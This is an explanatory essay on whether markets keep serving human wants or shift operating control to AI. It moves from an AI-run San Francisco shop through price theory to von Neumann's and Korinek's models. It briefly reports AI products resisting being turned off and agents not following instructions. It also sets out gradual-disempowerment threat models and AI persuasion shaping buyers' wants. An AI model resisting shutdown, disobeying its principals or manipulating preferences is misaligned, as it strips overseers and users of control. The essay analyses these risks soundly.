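# Does economic value follow human preferences, and would markets push control toward AI systems?

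## The two arguments and the terms they use

Since the late nineteenth century, most economists have explained prices by what buyers want. Some people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) reason that if things are worth making only because somebody wants them, an economy full of capable machines will still make what humans want, and markets alone will not shift control to the machines. Others argue that firms that let AI make their decisions will outcompete firms that don't, until humans no longer steer the economy, even if they still own all of it. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "control of the economy" can mean either whose wants it serves or who makes its decisions.

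### A shop with an AI manager

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI systems behave when acting on their own in the real world, opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. The company signed a three-year lease and left nearly everything else to Luna, an AI agent (software that takes actions to pursue a goal on someone's behalf). Blooloop reported that Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, and hired the human staff after phone interviews. Luna also deals with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). KTVU reported in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that the owners gave Luna $100,000 and the goal of turning a profit.

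A single candle on the shop's shelves can illustrate most of the terms in the dispute. Its price is the money a customer pays for it. Luna can put any number on the tag, but the candle sells only if some customer has a preference for it, which means ranking it above whatever else the same money would buy. The customer also needs purchasing power, which is money they can spend. If two people want the candle equally but one has no money, that person has no effect on what the shop stocks.

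A customer who buys a candle to burn is a source of final demand, which means buying something for its own sake rather than to make or sell something else. Luna's order to the candle supplier is derived demand, because the shop wants candles only if others will buy them. Suppose the supplier charges $8 per candle, ten customers would each pay $15 for one, and nobody else would pay more than $5. Luna then has a reason to order ten. An eleventh would lose the shop at least $3, even if the software confidently predicted a sale. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that something like this happened, and the AI's choice did not make the surplus candles valuable.

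The shop's use of Luna is derived demand too. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a paper on AI agents as market participants, point out that people have an agent compile price lists for gas grills to get a better grill, or the same grill with less effort, and not generally because they enjoy watching it work.

Andon Labs and Luna each control the shop in a different sense. Andon Labs has ownership, meaning legal title to the business and its income. Luna has operating control, since it makes the day-to-day decisions about how to use the budget and the premises. Giving an agent operating control while keeping ownership is delegation. The $100,000 became AI-directed capital, the term used in this dispute for assets whose use AI systems decide in practice, whoever holds the title.

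Revocability is the owner's practical ability to take back delegated decisions. It is presumably high at Andon Market, because the shop is an experiment that its owners could end at modest cost. They also set some limits from the start. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs built in protections for the people who work in its AI-run shops and cafés, though it describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers". Revocability can shrink while ownership stays unchanged. If the same company had four hundred shops in ten years and nobody on the payroll who had ever negotiated with a supplier, its owners would still have the legal right to stop using the software, but they would find it much harder to run the shops without it.

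The shop serves its customers, so far as they have money, and its owners, who want a profit and an interesting experiment. Luna's own leanings may also affect what the shop stocks. Bloomberg found that its picks included the word game Bananagrams and a handful of books about AI. Maybe shoppers in that part of San Francisco want books about AI, or maybe the model favors the subject. If the books don't sell, the shop loses money on them, and its budget limits how long that can go on.

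### The preference argument

What happens with the candle happens, on this view, throughout the economy:

1. A firm values an input (wax, a delivery van, an AI agent) for what it adds to the things the firm will sell.
2. A final good is worth what buyers will pay for it, which depends on their preferences and their purchasing power.
3. The final buyers are human.
4. Therefore production answers to human wants, however many steps lie between the input and the buyer.

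The conclusion is a version of consumer sovereignty, the claim that buyers' choices, not producers' wishes, determine what an economy makes. The reasoning works backwards along the supply chain. A chip factory sells to a data centre, the data centre sells computing time to Luna's operators, and the operators run a shop that sells candles. If nobody buys the final product, whether candles or something else, a business in the chain takes a loss and orders less next time.

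The argument has no premise about who runs the factory or the shop, so it would hold just as well if every manager in the chain were a machine. That is why people find it reassuring about AI. But it is weaker than it can sound. Production follows human wants in proportion to the money behind them, so the argument is compatible with an economy that caters lavishly to a few thousand people and ignores everyone else. The correction also comes after the fact, so investors can spend heavily for years on capacity that final buyers turn out not to want.

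### The competition argument

Here the premises are about firms and their rivals:

1. For a growing range of business decisions, AI decides better than people do, or about as well at much lower cost.
2. Firms that delegate such decisions to AI grow at the expense of firms that don't, and the rest copy them or shrink.
3. Human oversight of the AI takes time and money, so competition also penalises firms that insist on a lot of it.
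4. Therefore operating control passes to AI, whether or not any owner wanted that result for the economy as a whole.

Shahidi and colleagues support the first premise with two reasons to delegate. An agent may improve on decisions that people make badly because they lack information or mental capacity. It may also make decisions of similar quality, or perhaps somewhat worse, for far less money and effort. So the argument does not require AI to be wiser than a good human manager, and an AI that is mediocre at buying candles could be enough if it costs almost nothing.

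The argument depends most on the third premise, since humans would keep a good deal of control if they closely supervised the work they delegated. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how humans could lose influence without any sudden AI takeover, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect strict human oversight to put companies at a significant competitive disadvantage. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a manager on $30 an hour spends ten minutes checking each order Luna places, so each check costs $5. If a bad order loses the shop $500, checking saves money when it catches more than one bad order in a hundred. Once the software improves to one bad order in a thousand, each check saves 50 cents on average but still costs $5, and a rival that has stopped checking can undercut the shop.

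The same arithmetic favours keeping human review for large decisions. If signing a bad lease could lose $50,000, a $5 check that catches one such mistake in every thousand decisions saves an average of $50 per decision. Control would therefore probably pass to AI first for small, frequent decisions, and more slowly for large, rare ones. This assumes that the manager can recognise a bad decision on reading it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could keep doing so, given how fast, large in scale and complex AI work may become. If the reviewer catches few mistakes, review may not be worth its cost even for a very large decision.

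### How both can be true

If every shop, warehouse and factory worked on the model of Andon Market, humans would do all the final buying and own all the firms. Shops would stock what people were willing to pay for, and firms that misjudged this would fail. But no human would choose a supplier, set a price or decide where to build. Both arguments would be right about this economy, because the preference argument concerns whose wants the economy serves and the competition argument concerns who makes its decisions.

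People already live with a mild form of this separation. Someone with a pension usually owns small parts of hundreds of companies and makes no decisions in any of them, but still receives the pension. The AI case differs in that the managers, and perhaps their supervisors, would not be human.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, humans stay rich in absolute terms but steer a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the means to secure even basic needs. The competition argument can lead to relative disempowerment even if every premise of the preference argument holds. For absolute disempowerment to occur in a rich economy, at least one of those premises must fail, because people with ample purchasing power can buy food and firms have a reason to sell it to them.

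### Where they collide

One candidate is the premise that all final buyers are human. Luna spends money every week, but it buys to resell, so its orders depend on what customers want. If an AI system could keep part of the profit and spend it on something it sought for its own sake, such as more computing time to run itself, that spending would be final demand from a non-human buyer. A supply chain could then end with a machine, and "somebody wants this" would no longer imply "a human wants this".

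The preference argument also assumes that humans keep their purchasing power. Most households get their money by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, they may no longer be able to, and the wants of former workers would then have little effect on the market. Income from shares or payments from the state could fill the gap, but price theory doesn't guarantee that they would, and the outcome depends partly on politics.

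Finally, delegates have to serve their owners. Shahidi and colleagues say that people want an AI agent, like a human one, to be capable, know their preferences, and be faithful to them. They see two ways an agent can fail to learn what its principal (the person or firm it acts for) wants. The principal may be unable to spell it out, just as nobody could rank the entire Netflix catalogue on request, or the agent may misread what the principal did say. Better models reduce misreading but may not help when the principal can't spell out what they want. An agent can also understand its instructions and not follow them.

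This premise matters for both producers and consumers. An unfaithful manager wastes the shareholders' money, and an unfaithful shopping assistant buys things its user did not want, so the purchase no longer reveals a human preference. When revocability is high, either failure is survivable because the owner can replace the agent. But the competition argument gives reasons to expect revocability to fall, as firms dismiss the people who could have taken over. If agents become harder to replace, who makes the decisions starts to affect whose wants the economy serves.

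### The US economy today

Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) and labour's share at around 60%. They take these figures to describe a system of humans producing for other humans. The figures help show how far the premises about human buyers and their purchasing power hold today.

The consumption figure is still about right. It was 67.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026). That is an annual rate of $22.3 trillion (FRED, *Personal Consumption Expenditures*). Most of the remainder is spending by governments and businesses. Business investment is derived demand in the sense used here, because a firm that buys a new machine hopes to sell what the machine makes, although the national accounts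 count the machine as a final product.

Consumption's share of GDP has changed a lot over a longer period. The official annual series in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* gives 74% for 1929, 81.8% for 1932 and 62.7% for 1941. By 1944, with rationing in force, it was below half. A high share does not mean that consumers are doing well, since it peaked in the Depression, when business investment had collapsed. It also doesn't measure who makes decisions, because the accounts treat a candle from Andon Market the same as a candle from any other shop.

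The 60% figure for labour is out of date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) defines the labour share as the percentage of output paid to workers as compensation, assuming the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees. Its headline series covers nonfarm business, about 76% of GDP. Labour's share there averaged 62.4% in the 1980s, 61.7% in the 1990s and 55.5% since the start of 2020, according to S&P Global (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

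Labour's share is lower on a broader measure, which counts employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income generated in the US economy. It was 49.6% in the same quarter, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. Some of that decline comes from accounting, because many partners in law firms and hedge funds now receive their pay in a form that the statistics count as profit. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, adds that the accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would earn by letting out their own homes. Rental income rose 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, against 68% for wages and salaries, which lowers labour's share without any weakness in pay. That is a reasonable objection to the broad measure, but it does little to explain the record low in the nonfarm business series,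 which excludes owner-occupied housing.

The decline began in the 1970s, and economists have attributed it to cheaper computing, imports, weaker unions and the growth of very large, productive firms, so AI does not account for most of it. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis thinks AI may have added to the decline recently, because it can do some tasks that highly paid workers used to do.

Household spending has held up while labour's share has fallen, which bears on the premise about purchasing power. Households must be paying for more of what they buy with something other than current wages, such as dividends, pensions, state benefits or borrowing. This is modest evidence that human purchasing power can survive some loss of labour income. But the money may not stay spread as widely as wages are. Higher-income households, whose wealth the stock market had boosted, were driving most of the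 spending in late 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026).

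## 1871 to 1961: how economists came to explain prices by what buyers want

### Menger's account of inputs

In the mid-nineteenth century, economists usually explained prices by costs. On this account, a coat had value because valuable cloth and labour had gone into it. In *Principles of Economics* (1871), the Austrian economist Carl Menger argued instead that a good's value depends on how much the satisfactions it makes possible matter to people, regardless of the labour or materials that went into it.

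Mises Daily's *The Value of Goods of Higher Order*, a passage from the book, contains his objections to the cost theory. He thought the theory contradicted experience. For example, coats that nobody will wear aren't worth what their cloth cost. He also thought it was incomplete. Land and labour aren't made from other goods, so a theory that derives each good's value from the goods used to make it can't explain the value of land or labour.

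Menger called the things people consume directly goods of first order, and the inputs behind them goods of higher order. People care about eating, so they value bread, so bakers value flour, so millers value wheat. At each step, an input's value depends on the value people expect its product to have. Menger's example was a stock of saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal, along with the skilled labour to turn them into gunpowder in three months. The value of those ingredients depends on the price people expect gunpowder to have in three months, not on today's price, because nobody can sell the powder before then. Similarly, ice may be worthless in winter while the equipment for making next summer's ice is valuable.

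Most products need several inputs. To decide how much of a product's value to credit to each input, Menger compared what the owner could achieve with it and without it. According to Econlib's *Carl Menger*, mainstream economists still accept his view that inputs get their value from what they help to make.

### What a data centre rents for

Suppose users together pay $120 million a year for an online service. The operator spends $90 million a year on everything except the data centre, including staff, electricity and a normal return on its own money. Without the data centre, the operator would lose the $120 million in revenue but save the $90 million, so it would pay at most $30 million a year in rent. If several equally good operators want the data centre, their bids will push the rent close to that figure.

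Now suppose users want the service less and will pay only $100 million. The most the operator can afford in rent falls to $10 million. The building and its chips haven't changed, but a one-sixth drop in what users will pay has cut the rent by two thirds. If users would pay only $85 million, the operator wouldn't take the site even for free, and the owner would have to find someone with another use for it.

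The cost of building the data centre doesn't enter this calculation, but it does affect whether anyone builds another. Nobody who expects $10 million a year in rent will spend $300 million on a new site, so fewer sites open and the existing ones become scarcer. Costs therefore affect prices through supply, which Menger's theory allows. The $90 million also depends on what buyers want. Engineers and electricity cost that much because other firms would use them to make things for their own customers.

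The prices in this example don't depend on whether the buyers are human. Suppose buyers pursuing an AI system's goals replace all the human users, with the same budgets and the same willingness to pay. The humans used the service to edit holiday videos, and the new buyers use it to search for enormous prime numbers that no human cares about. They still pay $120 million, the other inputs still cost $90 million, and the data centre still rents for at most $30 million. Chip makers and power companies receive the same orders as before. If the AI systems come to want primes less and will pay only $100 million, the maximum rent falls to $10 million.

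The swap is artificial in one respect, because AI systems with money of their own would probably buy different things than people do. Seaside hotels might become cheaper and electricity more expensive. But prices would still follow what buyers want.

Menger took for granted that final buyers are human. He described the value of inputs as ultimately a form of the importance "we attribute to our lives and well-being", and in 1871 there was no other obvious candidate for a final buyer. But his derivation of input values doesn't depend on this assumption.

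### Whose wants get more weight

Menger traced value along one chain of production at a time, while general equilibrium theory covers all markets at once. Its best-known proof is in Arrow and Debreu's *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1954). In their model, each firm chooses the most profitable production plan at the going prices. Each consumer chooses the bundle of goods they like best among those they can afford. Their income comes from wages, sales of things they already own and a share of firms' profits. Arrow and Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, some set of prices leaves no good with more demand than supply.

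Arrow and Debreu called the buyers "consumption units". These are typically individuals or families, but the term explicitly includes institutions. A consumption unit needs a budget and a consistent ranking of the bundles it might buy. The ranking must also meet some technical conditions. For example, for every bundle there must be another that ranks higher. An AI system with a bank account and a stable goal could meet all these requirements.

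The conditions on income are more demanding. Arrow and Debreu pointed out that for an equilibrium to exist, everyone must have property or labour that they can sell at a price above zero. In one version of their theorem, everyone starts with some of every good, which they admitted was unrealistic. In another, everyone can supply some kind of labour that is always useful and that firms cannot produce. Both versions also assume that each consumer could survive without trading.

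The theory assumes that nobody is destitute. The more realistic version of the theorem also assumes that no firm produces labour, but a firm that runs AI workers produces something very close to it. If AI could do every kind of work, an equilibrium might still exist, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that the labour of people with nothing else to sell was worth something.

An equilibrium in this kind of model is Pareto efficient, which means that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Many very different outcomes pass that test, including some in which one person has nearly everything. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, showed which of them a competitive market picks. The market ends up where a planner would if the planner were maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utility (a number for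 how well someone's preferences are satisfied):

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first consumer's utility and α₁ is the weight on it. Each consumer's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more dollar. An extra dollar usually adds less to a rich person's utility than to a poor person's, so the rich person usually gets more weight.

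Suppose, for example, that Ana has $90,000, Ben has $10,000, and the only thing for sale is 100 crates of food. Each person's utility is the logarithm of the number of crates they have, so each extra crate adds less than the one before. The market price is $1,000 a crate, so Ana gets 90 crates and Ben gets 10. A planner who cared about them equally would give them 50 each. For the planner to choose the market's result, Ana's utility has to count nine times as much as Ben's, which is the ratio of their wealth. With other utility functions the ratio would differ, but as long as the two have similar tastes and money matters less to people who have more of it, the richer one counts for more. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Negishi's paper points out that the desires of those with the least need therefore get the greatest weight.

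If Ana is an AI system with the same $90,000 and the same utility function, her weight is still nine times Ben's, because in the theory prices depend on the wants of whoever can pay. The preference argument also depends on the payers being human. That claim has to be supported by facts about who owns property and who earns income, which economists use as starting points for the model.

### Hutt and the consumer as sovereign

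The phrase "consumers' sovereignty" comes from the economist William Hutt. In 1936 he wrote that consumers are sovereign as long as they keep the power to buy or refuse and have not handed it over to political institutions. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, stresses that Hutt meant this as an ideal for judging economic systems. Hutt didn't claim that actual markets lived up to it, and he doubted the social value of persuasive advertising. According to Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, he was concerned less with efficiency than with who should hold power in a free society.

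Other economists had already compared buying to voting. Frank Fetter wrote in 1905 that every penny spent in a market gives a right of vote, and Ludwig von Mises later called capitalism a consumers' democracy in which producers hold a mandate that buyers can revoke at once. In this democracy, Ana has nine votes and Ben has one. Hutt apparently accepted such unequal voting outside the market too. Desmarais-Tremblay notes that decades later Hutt proposed weighting political votes in South Africa by income or taxes paid, to counter the effects of giving black citizens the vote.

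As Mises argued, customers can withdraw their money quickly. This gives them direct power over what a firm sells, but only indirect power over who runs it. Shoppers at Andon Market can stop buying Luna's candles tomorrow, but if they would rather have a human manager, they can only shop elsewhere, and the owners may not know why they left.

Critics also said that Hutt ignored the wishes of producers. He replied that a producer who wants an input for its own sake is consuming it. The American economist Murray Rothbard objected, in the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, that consumers then rule by definition, and that what matters is which consumer rules. The same problem arises if an AI system controls the data centre, turns down the $30 million in rent and uses the machines to compute prime numbers for itself. By Hutt's definition, the system is then a consumer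 of data-centre services, and consumer sovereignty is intact even though no human gets anything from the site.

### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

A different worry is that human buyers get their wants from sellers. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. If the demons come on their own, it makes sense to find him the shirts. But if he has cultivated them, and each attempt to satisfy them stirs them up further, getting rid of some demons might help him more than getting more shirts.

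Galbraith thought that production in affluent societies creates wants that it then satisfies. People want what their neighbours have, so meeting one person's wants creates new wants in others. Producers also create wants deliberately through advertising. A later edition of *The Affluent Society* put US advertising spending at about $110 billion in 1987, though Galbraith granted that not all of it went on creating wants. He argued that wants which need this much encouragement can't be very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. He concluded that economists could not assume people are better off when the economy produces more.

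Galbraith's objection is to what economists infer from prices, and it doesn't challenge Menger's derivation. If a campaign persuades people to pay $50 for a shirt, the shirt sells for $50 and the cloth still gets its value from the shirt. Galbraith doubted that the sale is evidence that making the shirt did anyone much good.

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that production shapes wants but denied that Galbraith's conclusion followed. Apart from food, shelter and sex, he thought, people learn to want nearly everything from the society around them. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and schools work hard to give children a taste for literature. Hayek saw no reason to think his liking for Jane Austen was less his own, or mattered less, because he had learned it from others.

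Hayek also argued that a producer has limited power over what consumers want. Every producer tries to influence consumers, but so do its competitors, and people also learn from watching one another. Together these influences help shape tastes, and no single producer controls their combined effect. Hayek admitted that if a producer "could in fact deliberately determine" what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity, but he thought it obvious that no producer could.

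Suppose the data centre's operator can reliably raise what users will pay. Without a campaign, users will pay $100 million, and the site rents for at most $10 million. A $5 million campaign would raise what users pay to $120 million. After paying for the campaign and the other inputs, the operator could then offer up to $25 million in rent. The operator could not rely on ordinary advertising to do this, because a rival might run a better campaign or users might tell their friends that the service was dull.

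Suppose instead that the operator can set users' wants however it likes, within their budgets. It will choose the wants most profitable to satisfy. The service still sells for what users will pay, and the data centre still gets its value from the service. But the operator now decides what users will pay, so the chain that was supposed to start with the consumer starts with the producer. This isn't consumer sovereignty in any useful sense, even though every purchase is voluntary and every buyer is human.

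Hayek's example of literature doesn't help his argument when a seller can determine in advance what buyers will like. A teacher can assign *Emma*, but some pupils will hate it, and that possibility seems to be a large part of why the taste belongs to those who come to love it. The seller's buyers have no possibility of disliking what they are sold.

Competition between persuaders might help, though less than Hayek's argument suggests. If several firms can shape wants at will, no single firm controls a buyer's tastes, but those tastes may still depend on which firm is most persuasive. Advertising for rival brands partly cancels out, but firms have no reason to counter a message that serves them all, such as that people should save less and buy more of what the industry sells.

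Even a perfect persuader couldn't give people money they don't have, and Galbraith was probably right that hungry people will go on wanting food. But Hayek's defence of consumer choice depends on a claim about what producers are able to do. That claim is less obviously safe for AI systems that talk to each buyer separately than it was for billboards and television commercials in 1961. Researchers have since begun to measure how persuasive these systems are.

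### The theory applied to AI in 2026

In *The AI economy still depends on human nature* (2026), Daniel Sutter, an economist at Troy University, uses the idea that value is subjective to argue that human preferences will limit and shape what AI does. Engineers may regard an AI diagnosis as equivalent to a doctor's, he writes, but it is the patient's opinion that affects its price. Some readers want novels by people, which gives publishers a reason to guarantee that no AI wrote them. Colleges could have replaced lecturers with video recordings forty years ago, and he thinks they kept the lecturers because students and parents preferred them. He declines to guess how large the market for human work will be.

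This argument is good for things that buyers see and care about, but it is weaker for inputs. A reader who insists on a human novelist may not know or care whether software chose the paper supplier and set the print run. Buyers could pay extra for a book with humans in charge at every stage, but they would have to want that and be able to check it. So strong preferences for human work could coexist with AI systems making most business decisions.

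Sutter isn't worried about delegation, because people have always been free to hand their thinking to consultants or astrologers. But he says people will remain free to decide how to use AI provided that society stays free and human, and that human values will shape the economy "if AI serves us". He also mentions reports that some AI products try to keep users from turning them off, which he says can't be in the customers' interest. The competition argument is about whether those conditions will last, so his column doesn't count as a reply to it.

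In *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), Elija Perrier, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, tries to state such conditions formally. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Perrier starts from the first welfare theorem, the standard result that competitive equilibria are Pareto efficient. The usual theorem assumes that whoever makes a choice is also the one whose welfare is at stake, and that machines are just tools. Perrier's version begins by classifying each AI system as a tool, a delegate that chooses for somebody else, an agent whose own welfare counts because it directs itself, or a welfare subject whose welfare counts on other grounds, such as being conscious.

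When a delegate chooses for someone, the choice may not be the best one for that person. For example, a shopping agent might have to pick between two baskets of groceries at the same price. The fresh food is worth 10 to the user and the ready meals are worth 7, but the agent has learned imperfectly from feedback and scores them 8 and 9. It buys the ready meals, and the user loses 3. Every market clears, yet the user could have been better off without making anyone else worse off.

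Perrier proves a limit on this kind of loss. The agent's score minus the user's true benefit is +2 for the ready meals and −2 for the fresh basket. The loss can't exceed the difference between these two numbers, which is 4. So an agent whose scores are nearly right can do only a little damage with each choice. The calculation requires measuring score and benefit on the same scale, which would be hard to do with a real shopper.

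Small errors may also cancel out across many shoppers. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that agents' mistakes won't distort a market if each consumer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent when millions of people use the same few models. If one widely used model overrates ready meals, demand for them rises wherever people use it.

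Perrier's theorem guarantees that the market outcome is still efficient if certain conditions hold. Delegates must serve their users faithfully, or a mechanism such as liability must correct the difference. Any manipulation of another's beliefs or preferences must be compensated or regulated, which covers the case Hayek conceded to Galbraith. Buyers must also be able to verify what they are getting. If a condition fails, the outcome may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

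None of the conditions requires a human to make business decisions. If AI delegates faithfully ran every firm and did all the shopping, the economy could pass Perrier's test. It could also pass if institutions decided that AI systems' own welfare counted and those systems held most of the wealth. In that case, the economy could be efficient even if humans' share were as small as Ben's or smaller.

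One response would be to redistribute wealth. According to the second welfare theorem, under suitable conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by transferring wealth and then letting markets work. In June 2026 Perrier published a companion paper, also titled *Post-AGI Economies*, on why this might fail. An ordinary externality such as pollution harms people without changing their preferences, so economists can use those preferences to measure the damage. An AI system that changes what people want also changes the standard for measuring the damage. A government could tax AI-run firms and pay the money to households, so that people kept their purchasing power. But if the firms' systems had shaped what those households wanted, the households' spending would be poor evidence of whether the policy had made them better off.

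## From 2016: whether an economy could run without human buyers

### Robots and steel

In Menger's account, every chain of production ends with somebody who wants the product. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, is about whether a chain could instead form a loop, with firms buying from one another forever and no final buyer.

Alexander began with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers are supporting their families, and the chief executive wants a yacht. One of the eventual customers is a mother who wants a car so she can drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time because it is profitable. A fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. Finally, the mother is no longer the customer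 either, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between factories. If every company did the same, Alexander wrote, the economy could build mines, roads and robots very efficiently but for no purpose.

Most of these changes affect only who makes the decisions. A battery company whose chief executive is software still serves the mother as long as she buys cars that run on its batteries. So how she could disappear as a buyer is the step that most needs explaining.

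Alexander imagined two companies to show how a chain of trade might work without a human buyer. One uses steel to make mining robots, which it sells for money or steel. The other uses mining robots to produce steel, which it sells for money or robots. They could keep trading until they had filled the universe with steel and robots, even if nobody else wanted either. Alexander said he didn't know whether a whole economy's worth of goods could form such a loop.

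### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann had already worked out much of the answer in a model of such an economy, which he presented at Princeton in 1932 and later published in German at the invitation of Karl Menger, Carl Menger's son. In the English translation, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945), firms produce goods mainly from other goods. Each process uses up fixed amounts of some goods and yields fixed amounts of others one period later. Workers' food and other necessities count as inputs, much as fuel does, and all remaining income goes back into production. Peskin (2019) points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that the model does not distinguish producers from consumers.

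Alexander gave no figures for his two companies, but they fit the model with some invented ones. Suppose that making a robot uses up 1.6 tonnes of steel, and making a tonne of steel uses up 0.4 of a robot, because robots wear out. Each process takes one period.

The companies start with 100 robots and 200 tonnes of steel. The robot maker turns the 200 tonnes into 200 ÷ 1.6 = 125 robots. The steel company wears out the 100 robots making 100 ÷ 0.4 = 250 tonnes of steel. Both stocks grow by 25% each period. At that rate the loop doubles in just over three periods, and after 31 it is a thousand times as big.

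The technology also determines the price. Let p be the number of tonnes of steel that one robot trades for. The robot maker turns 1.6 tonnes into something worth p tonnes, and the steel company turns robots worth 0.4p tonnes into one tonne. If one business paid better than the other, resources would move into it, so in equilibrium the two returns are equal:

p ÷ 1.6 = 1 ÷ 0.4p

This gives p² = 4, so a robot trades for 2 tonnes and each company earns 25% a period. If a robot traded for 2.5 tonnes instead, the robot maker would earn 56% and the steel company would break even.

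Von Neumann proved that a similar result holds for any number of goods, provided that every process uses or produces at least a little of each. A steady growth path always exists, its growth rate equals the interest rate, and technology alone determines both. According to *Introducing Formalism in Economics* (2010), an article on the model, its prices match production costs whatever workers or producers prefer. If better robots meant that making a tonne of steel used up only 0.1 of a robot, the loop would grow by 150% a period and a robot would trade for 4 tonnes of steel, while a change in somebody's tastes would not change either figure.

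This looks like the cost theory of value that Carl Menger rejected, partly because it can't explain the value of land. Von Neumann avoided that problem by assuming unlimited natural resources and labour.

So an economy like Alexander's is possible, in the sense that firms could trade only with each other, at consistent prices and a steady profit, and keep growing. But growth isn't guaranteed. If making a tonne of steel used up 0.9 of a robot, the loop would shrink by about 17% a period, which is consistent with von Neumann's proof.

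But the model doesn't explain why anyone would set up such an economy or keep it going. Von Neumann assumed that all surplus income goes back into production. The technology also determines only what a robot is worth in steel, not what either is worth in candles. Someone who puts $1,000 into the loop earns 25% a period in robots and steel, but if nobody outside the loop wants these goods, the investor can't exchange them for anything they want.

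### Who would pay for it

Alexander raised much the same objection himself. The first companies must have sold to people, because there was nobody else to sell to. Later companies could sell to those companies, but every chain of sales would still end with a human unless some companies accidentally formed a loop, selling only to one another. A rich person could pay to create such a loop, but Alexander couldn't see why anyone would. He thought ownership worked similarly, since if people own the first company and it owns the second, people ultimately own both, but he wasn't certain that this always holds.

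As an example of an accident, he mentioned two pricing algorithms that reacted to each other until the price of a book on fly genetics passed $20 million. This is a weak precedent, because a seller can list a book at any price. Real robot and steel companies could go wrong like this only if their owners failed to notice, period after period, that their profits consisted of steel nobody wanted.

He also thought that errors might build up along a chain. Suppose a hundred companies stand between a mine and a human buyer, and each one meets its own customer's needs only 99% as well as it could. If the losses multiply, the mine meets the human's needs only 37% as well as it could. But a battery maker whose supplier keeps sending slightly wrong lithium can switch suppliers, and it has a reason to because its own customers will complain about the batteries. So errors should build up mainly where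 the next company can't detect them.

The economist Robert Murphy replied in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016) that Alexander had forgotten about the iron ore. He argued that robots can't multiply out of control if humans own the raw materials, because the robots would need human approval to get them. With the figures above, the ore's owners could charge up to 36% of all the steel before the loop stopped growing. If the owners had no use for steel, the companies would have to offer something else they wanted, so in either case the loop would have human customers again.

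Murphy's answer holds as long as humans own the ore and care what happens to it. But they could still sell the mine if the robot company offered them something they would rather have.

Alexander also described how non-human wants could be introduced deliberately. A philanthropist might set up an automated charity whose only goal was to support research in mathematics. If it held 0.1% of the money, about 0.1% of the economy would serve mathematics and the rest would still serve people. The charity's influence would depend on its purchasing power, just as Ana's purchasing power gave her nine times Ben's influence over the market. Unlike the robot and steel companies, the charity is a final buyer, and it differs from other final buyers only because it isn't human.

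### Korinek's humans and machines

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, built a model in which machines, which he called artificially intelligent agents, can be final buyers from the start. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, describes such an agent as one that acts on its own, senses and affects its surroundings, and pursues a goal.

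Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that firms invest in. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, described both as using up resources and supplying work, with numbers that grow or shrink depending on how much they get. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, "but the basic economic function is the same."

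In his simplest example, there is one good, the amount of land is fixed, and machines can do any work that people can. Suppose, using invented numbers, that total output is 8 × √N, where N is the combined number of human and machine workers. A person needs 1 unit of output a year to live and raise children, while a machine needs 0.2 for power, repairs and eventual replacement.

Without machines, the land supports 64 people, who produce 8 × √64 = 64 units and consume them all. Machines let the same land support more people. With 100 people and 300 machines, output is 8 × √400 = 160 units, of which the people use 100 and the machines 60. The land can't support more than 100 people, because another machine would use more than it added. Korinek called the set of best possible combinations of people and machines the Malthusian frontier, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations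 tend to grow until they run short of food.

| | People | Machines | Output | Used by people | Used by machines | Land owned by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 64 | 0 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 100% |
| Most people possible | 100 | 300 | 160 | 100 | 60 | 100% |
| Shared ownership | 75 | 825 | 240 | 75 | 165 | 54% |
| Machines only | 0 | 1,600 | 320 | 0 | 320 | 0% |

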